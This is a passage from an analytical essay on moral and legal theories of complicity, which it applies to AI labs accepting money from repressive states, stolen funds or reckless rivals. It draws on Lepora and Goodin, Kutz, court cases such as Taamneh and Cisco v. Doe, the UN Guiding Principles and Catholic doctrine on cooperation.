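Some invented numbers show how the equation works. Responsibility and contribution range from 0 to 1, and a murder has a badness of 100. A shopkeeper freely and knowingly sells the murderer an easily replaced tool, a contribution of 0.05. He doesn't want anyone to die, so his shared purpose is zero, but his blame is still 1 × 100 × 0.05, or 5. If the murderer instead takes the tool from him at gunpoint, his responsibility falls to zero, and so does his blame. The online summary similarly describes a bank teller who opens a vault at gunpoint as complicit but blameless, although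 the book's definition of complicity requires a voluntary act, which suggests that the teller isn't complicit at all.

A shopkeeper who freely sells the tool for a murder is to blame, even if he doesn't want the murder, because the sale helped carry out someone else's bad intention. Lepora and Goodin give the example of handing Sam a match, knowing he will use it to kill a man. The helper may intend only to hand over the match, but Sam's intention affects what kind of act that is. Sharing Sam's purpose would make the act worse. The degree of sharing would depend on how much of the purpose the helper shared, how strongly, and whether it guided what the helper did.

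### Measuring a contribution

Six measures determine the size of a contribution. *Centrality* is the most mathematical. To calculate it, Lepora and Goodin list the ways the wrong might happen, weight each by its probability, and ask what proportion of the total depends on the helper's act. Suppose a gang has a 60% chance of entering a bank with a stolen key, a 30% chance of tunnelling in and a 10% chance of bribing a guard. The person who stole the key has a centrality of 60%. Their centrality is still 60% even if the gang ends up using the tunnel, because people have to decide how to act before they know the outcome.

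Judging acts in advance also helps with wrongs that have many contributors. If four marksmen shoot a prisoner in the heart at the same moment, no single shot is necessary, but each would have been if the other three guns had jammed. All four marksmen therefore contributed. Centrality also depends on the size of the contribution. Hundreds of planes bombed Dresden in 1945, and in a raid like that each pilot's bombs ordinarily make the result a little worse.

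*Proximity* depends on how many choices and chance events separate the helper's act from the wrong. The more there are, the less certain it is that the act will lead to the wrong. *Reversibility* can make even a distant act matter, because an early step that nobody can undo may make all the later ones unavoidable. *Timing* matters because nobody can contribute to a wrong that is over, although excusing an abuse after it happens may help the practice continue.

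The *planning role* is the helper's part in designing the wrong, rather than following someone else's design. Lepora and Goodin compare a scientist who helps plan a nuclear bomb with one paid to do a technical job to someone else's specification. Both are complicit in making the weapon. Finally, *responsiveness* is how far the helper adjusts to make the plan succeed. Some helpers do only what the plan requires, even when they can see it will fail, while others watch what everyone is doing and adapt. A software supplier that delivers a standard product is less responsive than one that keeps modifying it to suit a secret police force.

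### When a complicit act is right

The formula measures *pro tanto* blame, which counts against an act but can be outweighed by other considerations. *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce* (Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues, 2024) applies the formula to doctors in fertility clinics that promote expensive extra treatments with little evidence behind them. The clinic can't provide most of these treatments without doctors, so a doctor who routinely offers them makes a significant contribution. The paper argues that she therefore has a duty to respond, for instance by challenging the clinic, reducing her own part, or openly justifying her part while raising concerns. Whether she is to blame overall depends on how she responds.

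Lepora and Goodin's main example of justified complicity comes from the aftermath of the 1994 genocide in Rwanda. More than two million people fled the country, many under pressure from the defeated Rwandan army, which had taken part in the genocide. The army's leaders took control of refugee camps across the border, where they diverted aid, trained fighters and used the refugees as human shields. In July a cholera epidemic killed tens of thousands of people in the camp at Goma, in what was then Zaire. Aid organisations could reach the sick only by working in camps that the army's leaders controlled.

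Some contributions mattered more than others. The decision to set up camps without separating soldiers from civilians was essential to everything that followed. The UN refugee agency later hired 300 people to keep order, let the camp leaders select them, and put the same leaders in charge of the food distribution lists. Food and water for cholera patients helped the army only if its leaders diverted them, and mattered to its plans only if it needed what they took. Lepora and Goodin conclude that the organisations were complicit but were right to provide medical help at the height of the epidemic. They argue that in other situations aid workers should leave because the harm they assist outweighs the good they do. They would rather an aid worker admit to helping with a wrong than deny it because her intentions were pure.

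The same reasoning applies to a doctor whom torturers ask to treat a prisoner. Lepora and Millum (2011), in *The Tortured Patient*, argue that she should weigh the consequences, what the prisoner wants, and how complicit the treatment would make her. In their view, she should sometimes treat him, and her complicity is low if she does so because he asks rather than because the torturers do. They add that her own profit or promotion is no justification.

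In a *Journal of Medical Ethics* symposium on the book, the philosopher Henry Shue's *Complicity and torture* (2016) accepted the general principle that helping can be right if it can be expected to reduce what the victims suffer. But Shue doubted that it applied to the CIA's methods of torture, which work mainly on the mind. A prisoner whose torturers have reduced him to compliance may be unable to express wishes that are really his own. The torturers rely on disorientation, so they won't let him build a relationship with one doctor. They also control everything so completely that the doctor can do nothing the torture regime doesn't require.

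In their reply, *On complicity and compromise* (2016), Lepora and Goodin grant that such a prisoner might fail the usual tests of competence. They argue that refusing to treat him for that reason would abandon him, and might also contribute to the torture by reinforcing the torturers' message that he is a helpless infant. This answers the worry about consent well. Shue's point about control is harder to answer, because the case for staying depends on being able to do some good that the torturers would not have chosen.

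Philippe Calain was more sympathetic in *Response to 'On Complicity and Compromise' by Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin* (2016). He wrote that newcomers to humanitarian ethics might be disconcerted to see aid work used as an example of complicity, but that aid workers do face dilemmas that leave them with a "distressful sense of complicity". Their distress is some evidence for the book's view, since people who had simply done the right thing would have less reason to feel it.

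These examples only partly support a lab that takes a repressive state's money. In them, the complicit act helps the victims of the wrong, the refugees and the prisoner, and most of them would want that help. The state's money mainly benefits the lab's customers and shareholders and, if its safety research succeeds, people everywhere. The state's prisoners benefit only as members of the public, and nobody asks them whether the deal is worth it. The deal may still be right, but the lab can't appeal to the victims' wishes, as the doctor can. The lab also stands to gain much more for itself than the doctor would be allowed to count as a reason for taking part.

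### The four cases, factor by factor

The table grades the lab in each of the four cases. Its last row leaves aside any good that the money does.

| | Passive stake | Stake with conditions | Stolen money | Rival's money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Badness of the wrong** | High | High | High | Disputed, possibly extreme |
| **Responsibility** | Full | Full | Depends on what the lab could have known | Full |
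| **Contribution** | Slight | Potentially large | None to a finished theft, large to keeping the money from its owners | Slight to moderate |
| **Shared purpose** | None | None or slight | None | Partial |
| **Blame** | Low | High | None or high | Uncertain |

*Badness* is high when a state locks up its critics or a thief takes people's savings. The rival's case is different because the wrong consists mainly of creating a risk. If racing to build AI threatens human survival, the badness is enormous, and even a tiny contribution produces a lot of blame. A lab that justifies its work by the lives it might save from extinction can't ignore the lives it might endanger by helping a reckless competitor.

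*Responsibility* is full in three of the cases because the lab signs freely and knows who the funder is. Competition puts pressure on the lab, but a company that would grow more slowly without the money is not coerced like a bank teller held at gunpoint. How badly the lab needs the money matters more to whether the deal is right on balance than to whether the lab chose it. When the money is stolen, responsibility depends on whether the lab knew, or could and should have known, about the theft. The lab bears no responsibility or blame if reasonable checks would not have exposed it. But a lab that noticed warning signs and stopped asking questions could and should have known.

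The cases differ most in *contribution*. A passive stake helps the state only through the extra return the shares bring. Before that return can pay for a prison cell, officials have to decide to sell the shares or borrow against them, move the money into the budget and spend it on repression. The lab doesn't help plan the repression or change what it does to assist it. Only reversibility counts against the lab, because it can't cancel the shares once it has sold them.

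Giving the security services access to AI models is much closer to the wrong than a share sale is, because an officer could use a model to search intercepted messages the same day. It is also more reversible, since the lab can in principle cut off access. How central the contribution is depends on whether the services could easily use another model. If the lab's engineers also adapt the system for surveillance, they become responsive to the plan, and the lab starts to resemble the consultants who install the regime's database.

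In the stolen-money case, the theft happens before the lab receives the money. A reviewer of Gregory Mellema's book *Complicity and Moral Accountability* argues that what lawyers call complicity after the fact is better understood as complicity in a second wrong, such as the thief's escape from justice. Similarly, a lab that knowingly keeps stolen money contributes to depriving the owners of it. It may also contribute to later thefts if the thief is still stealing and the investment makes him look respectable. FTX's fraud was still going on when Anthropic announced its round, so a contribution to later thefts is plausible. But it would make Anthropic blameworthy only if the company could and should have known about the fraud.

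*Shared purpose* is absent in the passive-stake and stolen-money cases, since the lab doesn't want anyone to suffer repression or lose their savings. The lab that gives security services access may come to share a little of their purpose if it wants them to be satisfied customers. The overlap is larger in the rival's case, because the lab and its rival both want to build the most capable AI, even if only one of them is willing to do it recklessly. A lab that cuts its own safety work to keep up is committing the wrong itself, rather than only contributing to the rival's.

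### Adding up the factors

One objection to the formula is that nobody knows how to calculate it. Badness has no agreed unit, yet the formula multiplies it and then adds the result to a term for shared purpose, which would have to be in the same unit. In the online summary's version, the shared-purpose term also omits badness, so sharing a shoplifter's purpose would add as much blame as sharing a torturer's, unless the score for shared purpose already reflects how bad the purpose is.

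The six measures of contribution raise a similar problem, because the formula gives no weights for comparing them. A share sale, for example, is distant from the wrong but hard to undo, while model access is close but revocable. Lepora and Goodin acknowledge that the factors can interact. The book's abstract describes the formula as a "decision heuristic", which is a rough guide rather than a precise measure. Slim finds the framework "a bit clunky" but useful. He also expects some readers to find it too consequentialist, because it lets good results justify helping with serious wrongs.

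Even without numbers, the formula shows which facts would remove blame altogether, and it can rank two cases that differ in only one respect. The stake with conditions is worse than the passive stake because the funder and the wrong are the same and the contribution is larger. Comparing either stake with the rival's money is much harder, because the wrong may be thousands of times worse while its probability and the lab's contribution to it are both in dispute. No choice of weights can settle that comparison without an estimate of the danger.

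A more sweeping criticism is that worrying about complicity is self-absorbed, because it focuses on the helper's purity instead of the people who need help. *Weight(s) of complicity* (2019) responds to an article that makes this argument about international aid work, and argues that neglecting complicity can be narcissistic too. An organisation confident of its good intentions may overlook how others are using it. This is at least as true of a company whose staff believe its success is good for the world.

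### Harm that would happen anyway

Suppose Red sells Pat a gun, and Pat uses it to commit a murder. In Mellema's analysis, which *An ethical defense of safer supply* summarises, Red enabled the murder even if Pat could have bought a gun elsewhere or used a kitchen knife. Gardner would agree. On Lepora and Goodin's centrality measure, Red's contribution counts for less the easier Red is to replace, because fewer of the ways Pat could commit the murder depend on Red's gun.

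The passive stake illustrates the disagreement. A large state fund can choose among thousands of investments, so very little of the state's repression depends on any one company's shares. The lab's contribution is therefore close to zero by the centrality measure. By Gardner's reasoning, if profits from the lab's shares pay for a prison, the lab contributed to the prison, even though profits from other shares would have paid for it instead.

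Each answer has an awkward consequence. If a hundred companies are all willing to supply a police state, each is almost completely replaceable. The centrality measure then assigns each company very little blame, and less as more suppliers become willing, even though the police get everything they want. Gardner avoids this result, but his account alone doesn't distinguish a company that sells a small stake in itself from one that sells a rare and powerful surveillance tool. It is more plausible to use his argument to decide whether the lab has anything to answer for, and centrality to decide how much. On that reading, a lab that sells a passive stake does contribute to the wrong, but only a little, and the exact degree depends on what the funder gains from this lab in particular.

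### Silent bystanders

Some people seem complicit in a wrong they did nothing to cause. In *Silence as Complicity and Action as Silence*, the philosopher J. L. A. Donohue describes a board member, Benedict, who knows that his corporation is doing something seriously wrong but says nothing to the board, the regulators or the press. Perhaps nobody would have listened, and perhaps he doesn't want the wrongdoing to continue. He still seems complicit, so contribution can't fully explain complicity. Donohue proposes instead that people have duties regarding how others think about right and wrong, and that those who fail in such a duty are complicit in the wrong it concerned.

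A defender of the contribution view can reply that silence is often a cause. Gardner argues that a parent who fails to stop someone from poisoning a child may be an accomplice, because failing to prevent a wrong can contribute to it. Lepora and Goodin judge contribution by what people could have expected at the time. So if Benedict had even a modest chance of changing the board's mind, his silence was a potential contribution, whether or not he would have succeeded. *Making sense of it all* applies their account to the scientists who knew that He Jiankui was planning to create genome-edited babies and told nobody who might have stopped him.

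That leaves cases in which speaking could not have made any difference. Stanbury and colleagues call knowing about a wrong and letting it pass, without contributing to it, *acquiescence*, and treat it as a separate failing that also calls for a response. This keeps the idea of contribution clear, but it implies that a powerless Benedict isn't complicit, which many people will find hard to accept. Donohue can call him complicit, but only with a theory of who has to speak up and when. Without one, anyone who stays quiet about any wrong could count as an accomplice. Benedict's seat on the board gives him a clear duty to speak, whereas a stranger who reads about the corporation in a newspaper has a much weaker one.

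A lab with a state fund among its shareholders is somewhere between the two. It has no seat in the state's government, but it has a relationship with officials and a public voice on how governments should use AI. If it used to criticise AI surveillance and stops after taking the money, then on the contribution view it can be blamed for giving up any influence it had. If it had no influence to give up, its silence can count as complicity only on a view like Donohue's. The lab can avoid the charge under either view by continuing to say in public what it said before, which is much easier than returning the investment.

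## Complicity as shared intent, in philosophy and law

Gardner thinks that accomplices always make some difference to what the wrongdoer does, but Christopher Kutz, a legal philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks that some make no difference. In his book *Complicity* (2000), he argues that people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally take part in it, even if the group would have done the same without them. This view could favor a lab that sells shares to a repressive state, because the lab may help the state slightly without intentionally taking part in its repression. Courts disagree over the closely related question of whether someone who helps with a crime must want it to happen or need only know about it.

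### The airmen over Dresden

Kutz's main example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in February 1945. According to Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, about 1,000 planes carrying 8,000 crewmen killed some 35,000 civilians in one night without bringing victory any closer, though historians now put the deaths nearer 25,000. Levine writes that just as many people would have died if 999 planes had flown.

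People usually think they are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it and could control whether it happened. Each airman can truthfully deny both, so by this standard nobody aboard the planes seems accountable for the deaths. In the chapter *Moral Accountability and Collective Action* (Kutz, 2000), Kutz calls this "the disappearance of individual accountability". He thinks it threatens to excuse people for most of the worst harms of modern life, since groups commit them.

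His solution starts with the example of a picnic, which Pauer-Studer retells in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*. One friend buys wine and another buys cheese. Neither purchase is itself a picnic, but any explanation of why either friend went shopping has to mention the picnic. Each has a *participatory intention*, an intention to do one's own part in something a group is doing. Because the two intentions have the same goal, each friend can say "we did it" but not "I did it".

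The airmen's intentions have the same structure. A navigator plots a course and a gunner watches for enemy fighters, and neither could explain what he was doing without mentioning the raid. An airman doesn't have to want the city to burn. He may hate the order and fly only because he fears a court martial, but he still intends to do his part in the raid. Kutz concludes that each airman is accountable for the raid as a whole, "independently of the actual difference I make".

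That doesn't make each airman as guilty as a man who burned down Dresden alone. *Complicitous Accountability* (Kutz, 2000) holds that anyone with a participatory intention is accountable in some form, but that the form depends on what he did and how he is related to the victims. Levine thinks that nobody should accuse the airmen of homicide. But an airman who said he didn't care about the raid, because he hadn't affected the number of dead, would be morally defective. He owes the dead regret and self-scrutiny that someone who spent the war in Iowa doesn't owe them.

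### What a lab and its shareholder plan together

A lab and its shareholder share a plan. Both intend the lab to build models, sell them and become more valuable, and the shareholder's part is to supply capital. On Kutz's view, this makes the shareholder accountable for what the lab does. His chapter *Complicity, Conspiracy, and Shareholder Liability* (Kutz, 2000) discusses investors' liability for harms their companies cause. Levine adds that people who buy stock in a company whose negligence kills someone have a moral problem, even if they had no reason to know about the negligence.

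A developer isn't automatically accountable for what its funders do. Two people who own a restaurant together are both accountable if its food poisons customers, but neither is accountable for burglaries the other commits. When a state's police arrest a critic, a lab in which the state holds shares isn't doing its part in the arrest, and we can explain why the lab sold the shares without mentioning the arrest.

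One of Kutz's own examples seems to weaken this defence. Miriam, a pacifist, works in a university laboratory on technology that the US Defense Department funds and will probably use in weapons. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the department's project, so she takes part in it whatever she tells herself.

An AI lab with a police state among its funders is in a position much like Miriam's, except that its funder may want only a financial return. The Defense Department pays for Miriam's research because it wants the weapons, so her results are a step in its plan. A fund that wants only a return would be just as satisfied with a profitable brewery, and nothing the lab discovers is a step towards the state's prisons. But if the state invests because it wants the technology for its police, and the lab knows this and goes along with it,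 the lab has much less of an excuse than a brewery would.

The lab would join the state's plan if it took on a task within it. For example, if it agreed to build a tool that meets the security ministry's requirements, its engineers couldn't explain their design without mentioning what the police want to do. The lab could also join the plan by promising silence. *Silence as Complicity and Action as Silence* contrasts Benedict, the board member who says nothing, with a museum guard who deliberately doesn't sound the alarm as a thief walks past. A lab resembles the guard if it promises not to mention the state's political prisoners so that the state can hold them with less trouble, but it hasn't joined the plan if it stays quiet because the subject has become awkward.

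### Objections to Kutz

Kutz defends his view against Gardner in *Causeless complicity* (Kutz, 2007), an article about the US government lawyers who wrote memos defending the harsh interrogation of detainees after the September 2001 attacks. Much of the abuse would probably have happened without the memos, so if accomplices have to make a difference, the lawyers may not have been accomplices.

Kutz supports his position with two old cases. In New Zealand, a man named Larkin overheard some men at a party talking about robbing a liquor store and went to stand guard outside without telling them. The burglary was over by the time he arrived, so the court convicted him only of being an accessory after the fact. Kutz argues that if Larkin had come earlier, the law would have counted him as an accomplice, even though he would have changed nothing, since the burglars didn't know he was there and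 he never warned them. In Alabama in the 1890s, a judge named Tally tried to stop a telegram that would have warned a man of his killers' approach. A court held that depriving the man of one chance of escape was enough to make Tally an accomplice, even if the man would not have used it. Kutz concludes that an accomplice's help only has to be of a kind that *could* have contributed. This brings him closer to Lepora and Goodin, who also judge a contribution by what might have happened.

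Other critics argue that the airmen did make a difference. Each plane's bombs may have affected which streets burned and when, so each crew helped cause the destruction that actually occurred. A small share of an enormous harm can also be large. On Kutz's figures, more than four people died for every airman. Kutz could reply that this average doesn't show that any one airman killed four people who would otherwise have lived. Even so, Dresden is weaker evidence against the contribution view than he suggests, because its defenders can also hold the airmen accountable.

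Many harms also involve no shared plan. Fishermen can together wipe out a cod stock while each intends only to make a living. In his chapter *Problematic Accountability*, Kutz accepts that his principle doesn't ordinarily cover such people. He separately discusses *facilitation*, which is helping someone do wrong without intending to promote the wrong. For the lab, selling a passive stake is facilitation if it is complicity at all. Kutz's principle can therefore rule out the lab's participation in repression, but not all responsibility for it.

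Pauer-Studer worries that people will describe their intentions in whatever way makes them look innocent. Kutz imagines an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them go into land mines. If the engineer insists that he only designs modules, Kutz answers that this makes no psychological sense, given how closely the engineer works with the company. But some people deceive themselves so well that they feel no tension, and Pauer-Studer argues that their peace of mind shouldn't excuse them. She would check whether their account of their job is coherent, given their employer's rules and aims. Her example is Konrad Morgen, a judge in the Nazi SS, whose role depended on the SS's norms. Her approach suits companies better than Kutz's, because contracts and product specifications are easier to examine than executives' states of mind.

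Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, proposes a different basis for blaming people whose help makes no difference. In one example, hundreds of criminals each give a little money to hire an assassin, and together they give far more than he charges, so no single donation is needed. Bazargan-Forward holds that each donor is liable for the murder because someone else is acting on the donor's behalf. A lab doesn't authorise its shareholder to do anything. If anything, shareholders give authority to the managers who run the company for them. This theory and Kutz's therefore lead to the same answer about the passive stake.

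### Must an accomplice want the crime?

The law doesn't always require an accomplice to join a group. Bazargan-Forward imagines a woman with a grudge against a bank who sees strangers robbing it and distracts an approaching police car. The robbers never learn of her help, so they aren't acting together with her. She is still an accomplice in English and American law, because she helped and wanted the robbery to succeed.

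Courts disagree about whether someone is an accomplice if she knows that she is helping with a crime but doesn't care whether it happens. Kutz reported in 2007 that knowledge was enough in Britain and the Commonwealth, while most American courts required purpose. In an influential American case from 1938, Judge Learned Hand wrote that an accomplice must take part in the crime "as something he wishes to bring about".

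International criminal law has the same division. Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, covers a person who assists a crime "for the purpose of facilitating" it. The next subparagraph covers some people who contribute to a group's crime merely knowing what the group intends. The earlier tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda generally convicted people who knowingly assisted a crime, if their help had a substantial effect on it. In 2013, the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals judges acquitted a former army chief on the grounds that his help was not "specifically directed" at the crimes. A different panel rejected that requirement less than a year later.

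The purpose standard protects ordinary trade, but it can also protect sellers who are indifferent to grave harm. In 1946, a British military court convicted two men whose firm had supplied Zyklon B gas to Auschwitz, because they had known that the SS was using it to kill people. As far as anyone could show, they only wanted to sell gas. The knowledge standard covers them, but it could also cover many merchants whose customers include criminals. Hajdin (2023), in *Neutral Business Assistance and the Limits of Complicity Under International Criminal Law*, examines the hard cases in between, such as legally selling generic computers at market prices to people who use them to abuse others. A fair-priced sale of shares to a repressive state's fund is likewise legal, routine and not meant to help with any crime, but it may increase what the state can do.

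American courts faced a similar case over oil. The Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law, lets foreigners sue in federal court over certain violations of international law. Residents of southern Sudan used it to sue Talisman, a Canadian company in an oil consortium there, over atrocities the government committed during a civil war. *Presbyterian Church of Sudan v. Talisman Energy* (2009) records that more than half of the consortium's profits went to the government. According to the International Crimes Database's summary, the appeals court looked to international law and required proof that Talisman had acted with the purpose of advancing the abuses. The residents lost because they couldn't prove this. Critics replied that the Rome Statute governs one court and doesn't settle what international law requires elsewhere.

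If paying a government large sums while it attacks civilians isn't enough to make a company complicit, selling a small stake to that government's investment fund certainly isn't. This conclusion depends entirely on the purpose standard. A court that required only knowledge and substantial help would have had to decide how much Talisman's money and facilities contributed to the attacks.

### The burglar's bookkeeper and the terrorists' tweets

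The leading American case on knowledge and substantial help is *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983). Linda Hamilton lived for five years with Bernard Welch, a professional burglar who killed a doctor during a break-in. She wasn't there and hadn't wanted anyone to die, but she had kept the books and typed the letters for his sales of stolen goods. The court made her pay damages for the killing because she had been generally aware of her role in an illegal enterprise and had knowingly given it substantial help. To judge whether help is substantial, the court considered the kind of wrong, how much help the defendant gave and for how long, whether she was present, her relationship with the wrongdoer, and her state of mind.

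Congress later pointed to *Halberstam* as the framework for suits against people who aid terrorists. In 2017, an Islamic State gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub, and relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They argued that the companies knew the group was using their platforms to recruit and raise money, and that their algorithms recommended its posts. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the companies. It held that aiding and abetting means "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in another's wrongdoing. The companies had treated the Islamic State like any other user and had given no special help with the attack.

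*Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*, on the Transnational Litigation Blog, explains that the justices feared a looser rule would make ordinary merchants liable for any misuse of what they sell. But they didn't adopt a strict purpose test. The more help someone gives, the less guilty their state of mind has to be for them to be liable. The relatives also said that Google had shared advertising revenue with the Islamic State. The Court objected that the complaint gave no amounts, so Google might have paid only $50. It didn't dismiss the claim on the grounds that money is neutral.

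### Cisco and the Golden Shield

The closest American case to selling AI to a police state ended in June 2026. Members of Falun Gong, a Chinese spiritual movement, had sued the networking company Cisco in 2011 under the Alien Tort Statute. According to the allegations set out in Justice Sotomayor's dissent in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), Cisco's sales materials promised to tailor a surveillance system called the Golden Shield to the Communist Party's campaign against Falun Gong. The plaintiffs also alleged that Cisco engineers in California built tools that identified believers from their internet activity and kept improving the system for years, and that Chinese officials used the information to find and torture people. Cisco denies that it customised its products for repression, and no court has tried the facts.

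If the allegations are true, Cisco built a feature to identify Falun Gong members, and its engineers could not have explained that feature without mentioning the campaign to persecute them. Kutz would therefore count the company as a participant. Designing the feature for that campaign would also be good evidence of purpose.

The appeals court had let the case go ahead, holding that knowledge was enough. Cisco asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the right standard was knowledge or purpose, but the Court limited its review to two other questions. On 23 June it ruled, by six votes to three, that federal courts may not create new rights to sue under the Alien Tort Statute, including for aiding and abetting. Justice Barrett's majority opinion left such decisions to Congress, partly because these suits can interfere with foreign policy. The Court also held that a separate law on torture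 doesn't allow suits against those who only aid torture, and two of the three dissenters agreed on that point.

So the Court decided who may create a right to sue, not whether Cisco was complicit. Sotomayor wrote that everyone agreed the alleged conduct, if proved, would violate international law. Still, *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) describes the ruling as largely closing off a significant legal risk for multinational companies. A lab can no longer infer much about its complicity from the fact that foreign victims can't sue it in an American court.

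### Causing, contributing and being linked

The Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, also give companies a standard that doesn't depend on lawsuits. They aren't binding law, but many companies and governments have adopted them. They describe three ways a company can be involved in an abuse, none of which requires the company to intend it.

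A company *causes* an abuse when its own conduct is enough to bring it about, as when a factory owner locks workers in. It *contributes* when it helps or pushes someone else to commit the abuse. A 2012 guide from the UN human rights office gives the example of handing data on internet users to a government that uses it to prosecute dissidents. A company is *directly linked* to a business partner's abuse when the abuse is connected to the company's operations, products or services, but the company neither caused nor contributed to it. For example, a clothing brand is directly linked to child labour if its supplier secretly passes the brand's embroidery to child workers.

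The duties differ too. A company that causes or contributes to an abuse should stop doing so and help repair the harm. A company that is only linked doesn't have to provide the remedy, but it should use its *leverage*, meaning its ability to change the wrongdoer's behaviour. If it has too little leverage, it should try to get more, for instance by acting with other companies. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, taking into account how severe the abuse is, how crucial the partner is to the business, and whether leaving would harm people.

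A shareholder's unrelated abuses probably don't count as linked to the company. Owning shares creates a relationship, but the abuse must also be connected to what the company does or sells. If police beat a prisoner in a state that holds 0.1% of a lab, the beating has no connection to the lab's models or offices. The UN human rights office has said that even minority investors can be linked to abuses by the companies they invest in, but that is the opposite relationship. As in Kutz's theory, responsibility falls mainly on the investor for what the company does.

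One could object that capital is an input, like cobalt. A phone maker is linked to child labour in a cobalt mine because the cobalt ends up in its phones. If a state earned the money it invests in a lab by forcing migrants to work, perhaps the lab is linked to forced labour in the same way. The analogy is reasonable where someone can trace the money to the abuse, but it doesn't extend to everything the state does, just as a phone maker isn't linked to a mine owner's domestic violence.

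Even where a lab is linked to an investor's harms, it has limited leverage over the investor. A company can threaten to stop buying from a supplier, but it can't expel a shareholder who has broken no agreement, so a lab has to use most of its leverage before it accepts the investment. Labs that share a state investor could demand terms together, although each would have to trust the others not to make a separate deal.

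### Applying the tests to the four cases

By nearly every test, a lab isn't complicit merely because a repressive state's fund holds a passive stake in it. The lab and the fund share a plan to make the lab valuable, but the lab's purpose isn't to help the state repress anyone. The lab does know about the repression, so under the knowledge standard it would be complicit if its help were substantial. A slightly better return on one of the fund's many investments probably isn't substantial help. Under the Guiding Principles, the state's abuses are linked to the lab's business only if they produced the money the fund invested.

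In the stake with conditions, the lab's complicity depends partly on what the security services receive. If they get the same model as every other customer, the lab can deny that it wants to help with repression, and a court that required purpose might accept this. The denial would be weaker than the one in *Taamneh*, because the lab negotiated this access with this customer. If the lab knows that the services use the model to hunt dissidents, and the model makes a real difference, the lab meets the knowledge standard and contributes to the harm under the Guiding Principles. Once its engineers adapt the model for hunting dissidents, the lab has also joined the state's plan in Kutz's sense. Its conduct is then close to what Catholic moral theologians call formal cooperation, or intending the wrong that one helps with.

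A lab that takes stolen money in good faith has neither the intention nor the knowledge that any of these legal standards requires. If it learns the truth later but keeps the money, under the Guiding Principles it should help repair the owners' loss. The lab's position is much worse if it knows about the theft while the thief is still stealing. Like Linda Hamilton, it would then be helping to turn loot into respectable assets as part of a continuing business, and it could not defend itself by saying that it never wanted anyone robbed.

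The legal tests hardly apply to the rival's money, because aiding and abetting requires an underlying wrong that the law recognises, and building AI too fast generally isn't one. Kutz's theory is more useful. Two labs that race each other don't share a plan to race, since each is trying to win, and in that respect they resemble the cod fishermen. A rival that buys a stake in the lab joins the lab's project, but this doesn't make the lab a participant in the rival's project. The lab does become a participant if the two agree to develop models together, or if it takes on work that speeds up the rival's own. If the lab's own project is reckless, the lab is a principal wrongdoer and the rival, as a shareholder, is its accomplice.

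## Formal and material cooperation in Catholic moral theology

Catholic theologians were debating complicity centuries before courts divided over whether it requires purpose or only knowledge. Their method combines intention and contribution, which Kutz and Gardner treat as rival explanations of complicity. They first consider whether the helper intends the wrong. If she doesn't, they then consider how closely she contributes to it and how good her reason for helping is. Readers who disagree with the Church about which acts are wrong can still apply the method to any act they think is wrong.

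### The servant and the ladder

In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned 65 moral opinions that he considered too lenient. One concerned a servant who knowingly helps his master climb through a window to rape a young woman, by offering his shoulders as a step, carrying the ladder or opening a gate. According to this opinion, the servant doesn't sin mortally if he acts from fear of serious harm, such as ill-treatment, angry looks from his master or dismissal. As Flannery (2021) points out in *Avoiding illicit connection with evil*, the servant doesn't necessarily want the rape to happen. The condemnation therefore implies that people can share in a grave wrong they don't want, and that the fear of losing a job may not excuse them.

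Alphonsus Liguori (1696–1787), founder of the Redemptorist order, gave the most influential later analysis. He called cooperation *formal* when it contributes to the wrongdoer's bad will, and *material* when it contributes only to the bad action, without the helper intending it. Formal cooperation is always wrong, while material cooperation is sometimes permissible.

Theologians still disagree about what it means to contribute to someone's will. On the usual reading, the helper has to share the wrongdoer's bad intention. The American theologian Germain Grisez takes this view in *Formal and Material Cooperation in Others' Wrongdoing*, which the website Catholic Bridge reproduces. He imagines two police officers whose job is to keep anti-abortion campaigners away from women approaching a clinic. George has invested in the clinic and wants the women to have their abortions. Jane opposes abortion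 but fears losing her job. They do the same thing, but George cooperates formally and Jane only materially.

A helper can share a wrongdoer's intention without approving of it. In another of Grisez's examples, Christine runs a temp agency and wants a contract with a company that expects "hostesses" to provide sexual services. She finds this repugnant, so she keeps it out of the contract, but she arranges for an escort service to supply the women and passes its bills on to the company. Grisez concludes that she cooperates formally, because she wins the contract by getting the escort service to provide prostitutes.

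Flannery thinks Liguori had something broader in mind. Liguori held that a servant may never carry love letters to his master's mistress, even out of grave fear, though the servant might not care about the affair. In Flannery's interpretation, the master's aim gives the scene its purpose, and anyone who plays a part in that scene cooperates formally. The scene of an abortion includes a medical student who reluctantly hands instruments to the doctor, but probably not a hospital receptionist who turns visitors away during every kind of operation. This is close to Kutz's view that we can't explain what a participant is doing without mentioning the group's project.

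Liguori's verdicts are hard to reconcile. He thought it wrong in itself for a servant to take even small gifts of food to a prostitute on his master's behalf. Yet he called holding a ladder for a thief "truly indifferent", since people also hold ladders for honest reasons. Flannery notes that someone could say the same of delivering gifts.

### Degrees of closeness

Material cooperation can be closer to the wrong or further from it. Kaveny (2000), in *Appropriation of Evil*, explains the three traditional distinctions:

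- Cooperation is *immediate* if the helper's outward act completely overlaps with the wrongdoer's, and *mediate* if there is some distance between them. Patty Hearst, an heiress whose kidnappers took her along on a bank robbery in 1974, cooperated immediately even if she didn't intend the robbery. An onlooker usually can't tell immediate material cooperation from formal cooperation, and most of the older textbooks were very reluctant to allow it except under duress.
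- Mediate cooperation is *proximate* or *remote*, depending on how near it is to the wrong in time, place and causation.
- Cooperation is *necessary* if the wrongdoer can't succeed without it, and *contingent* if he would succeed anyway. This concerns whether a funder needs the lab, rather than whether the lab needs the money.

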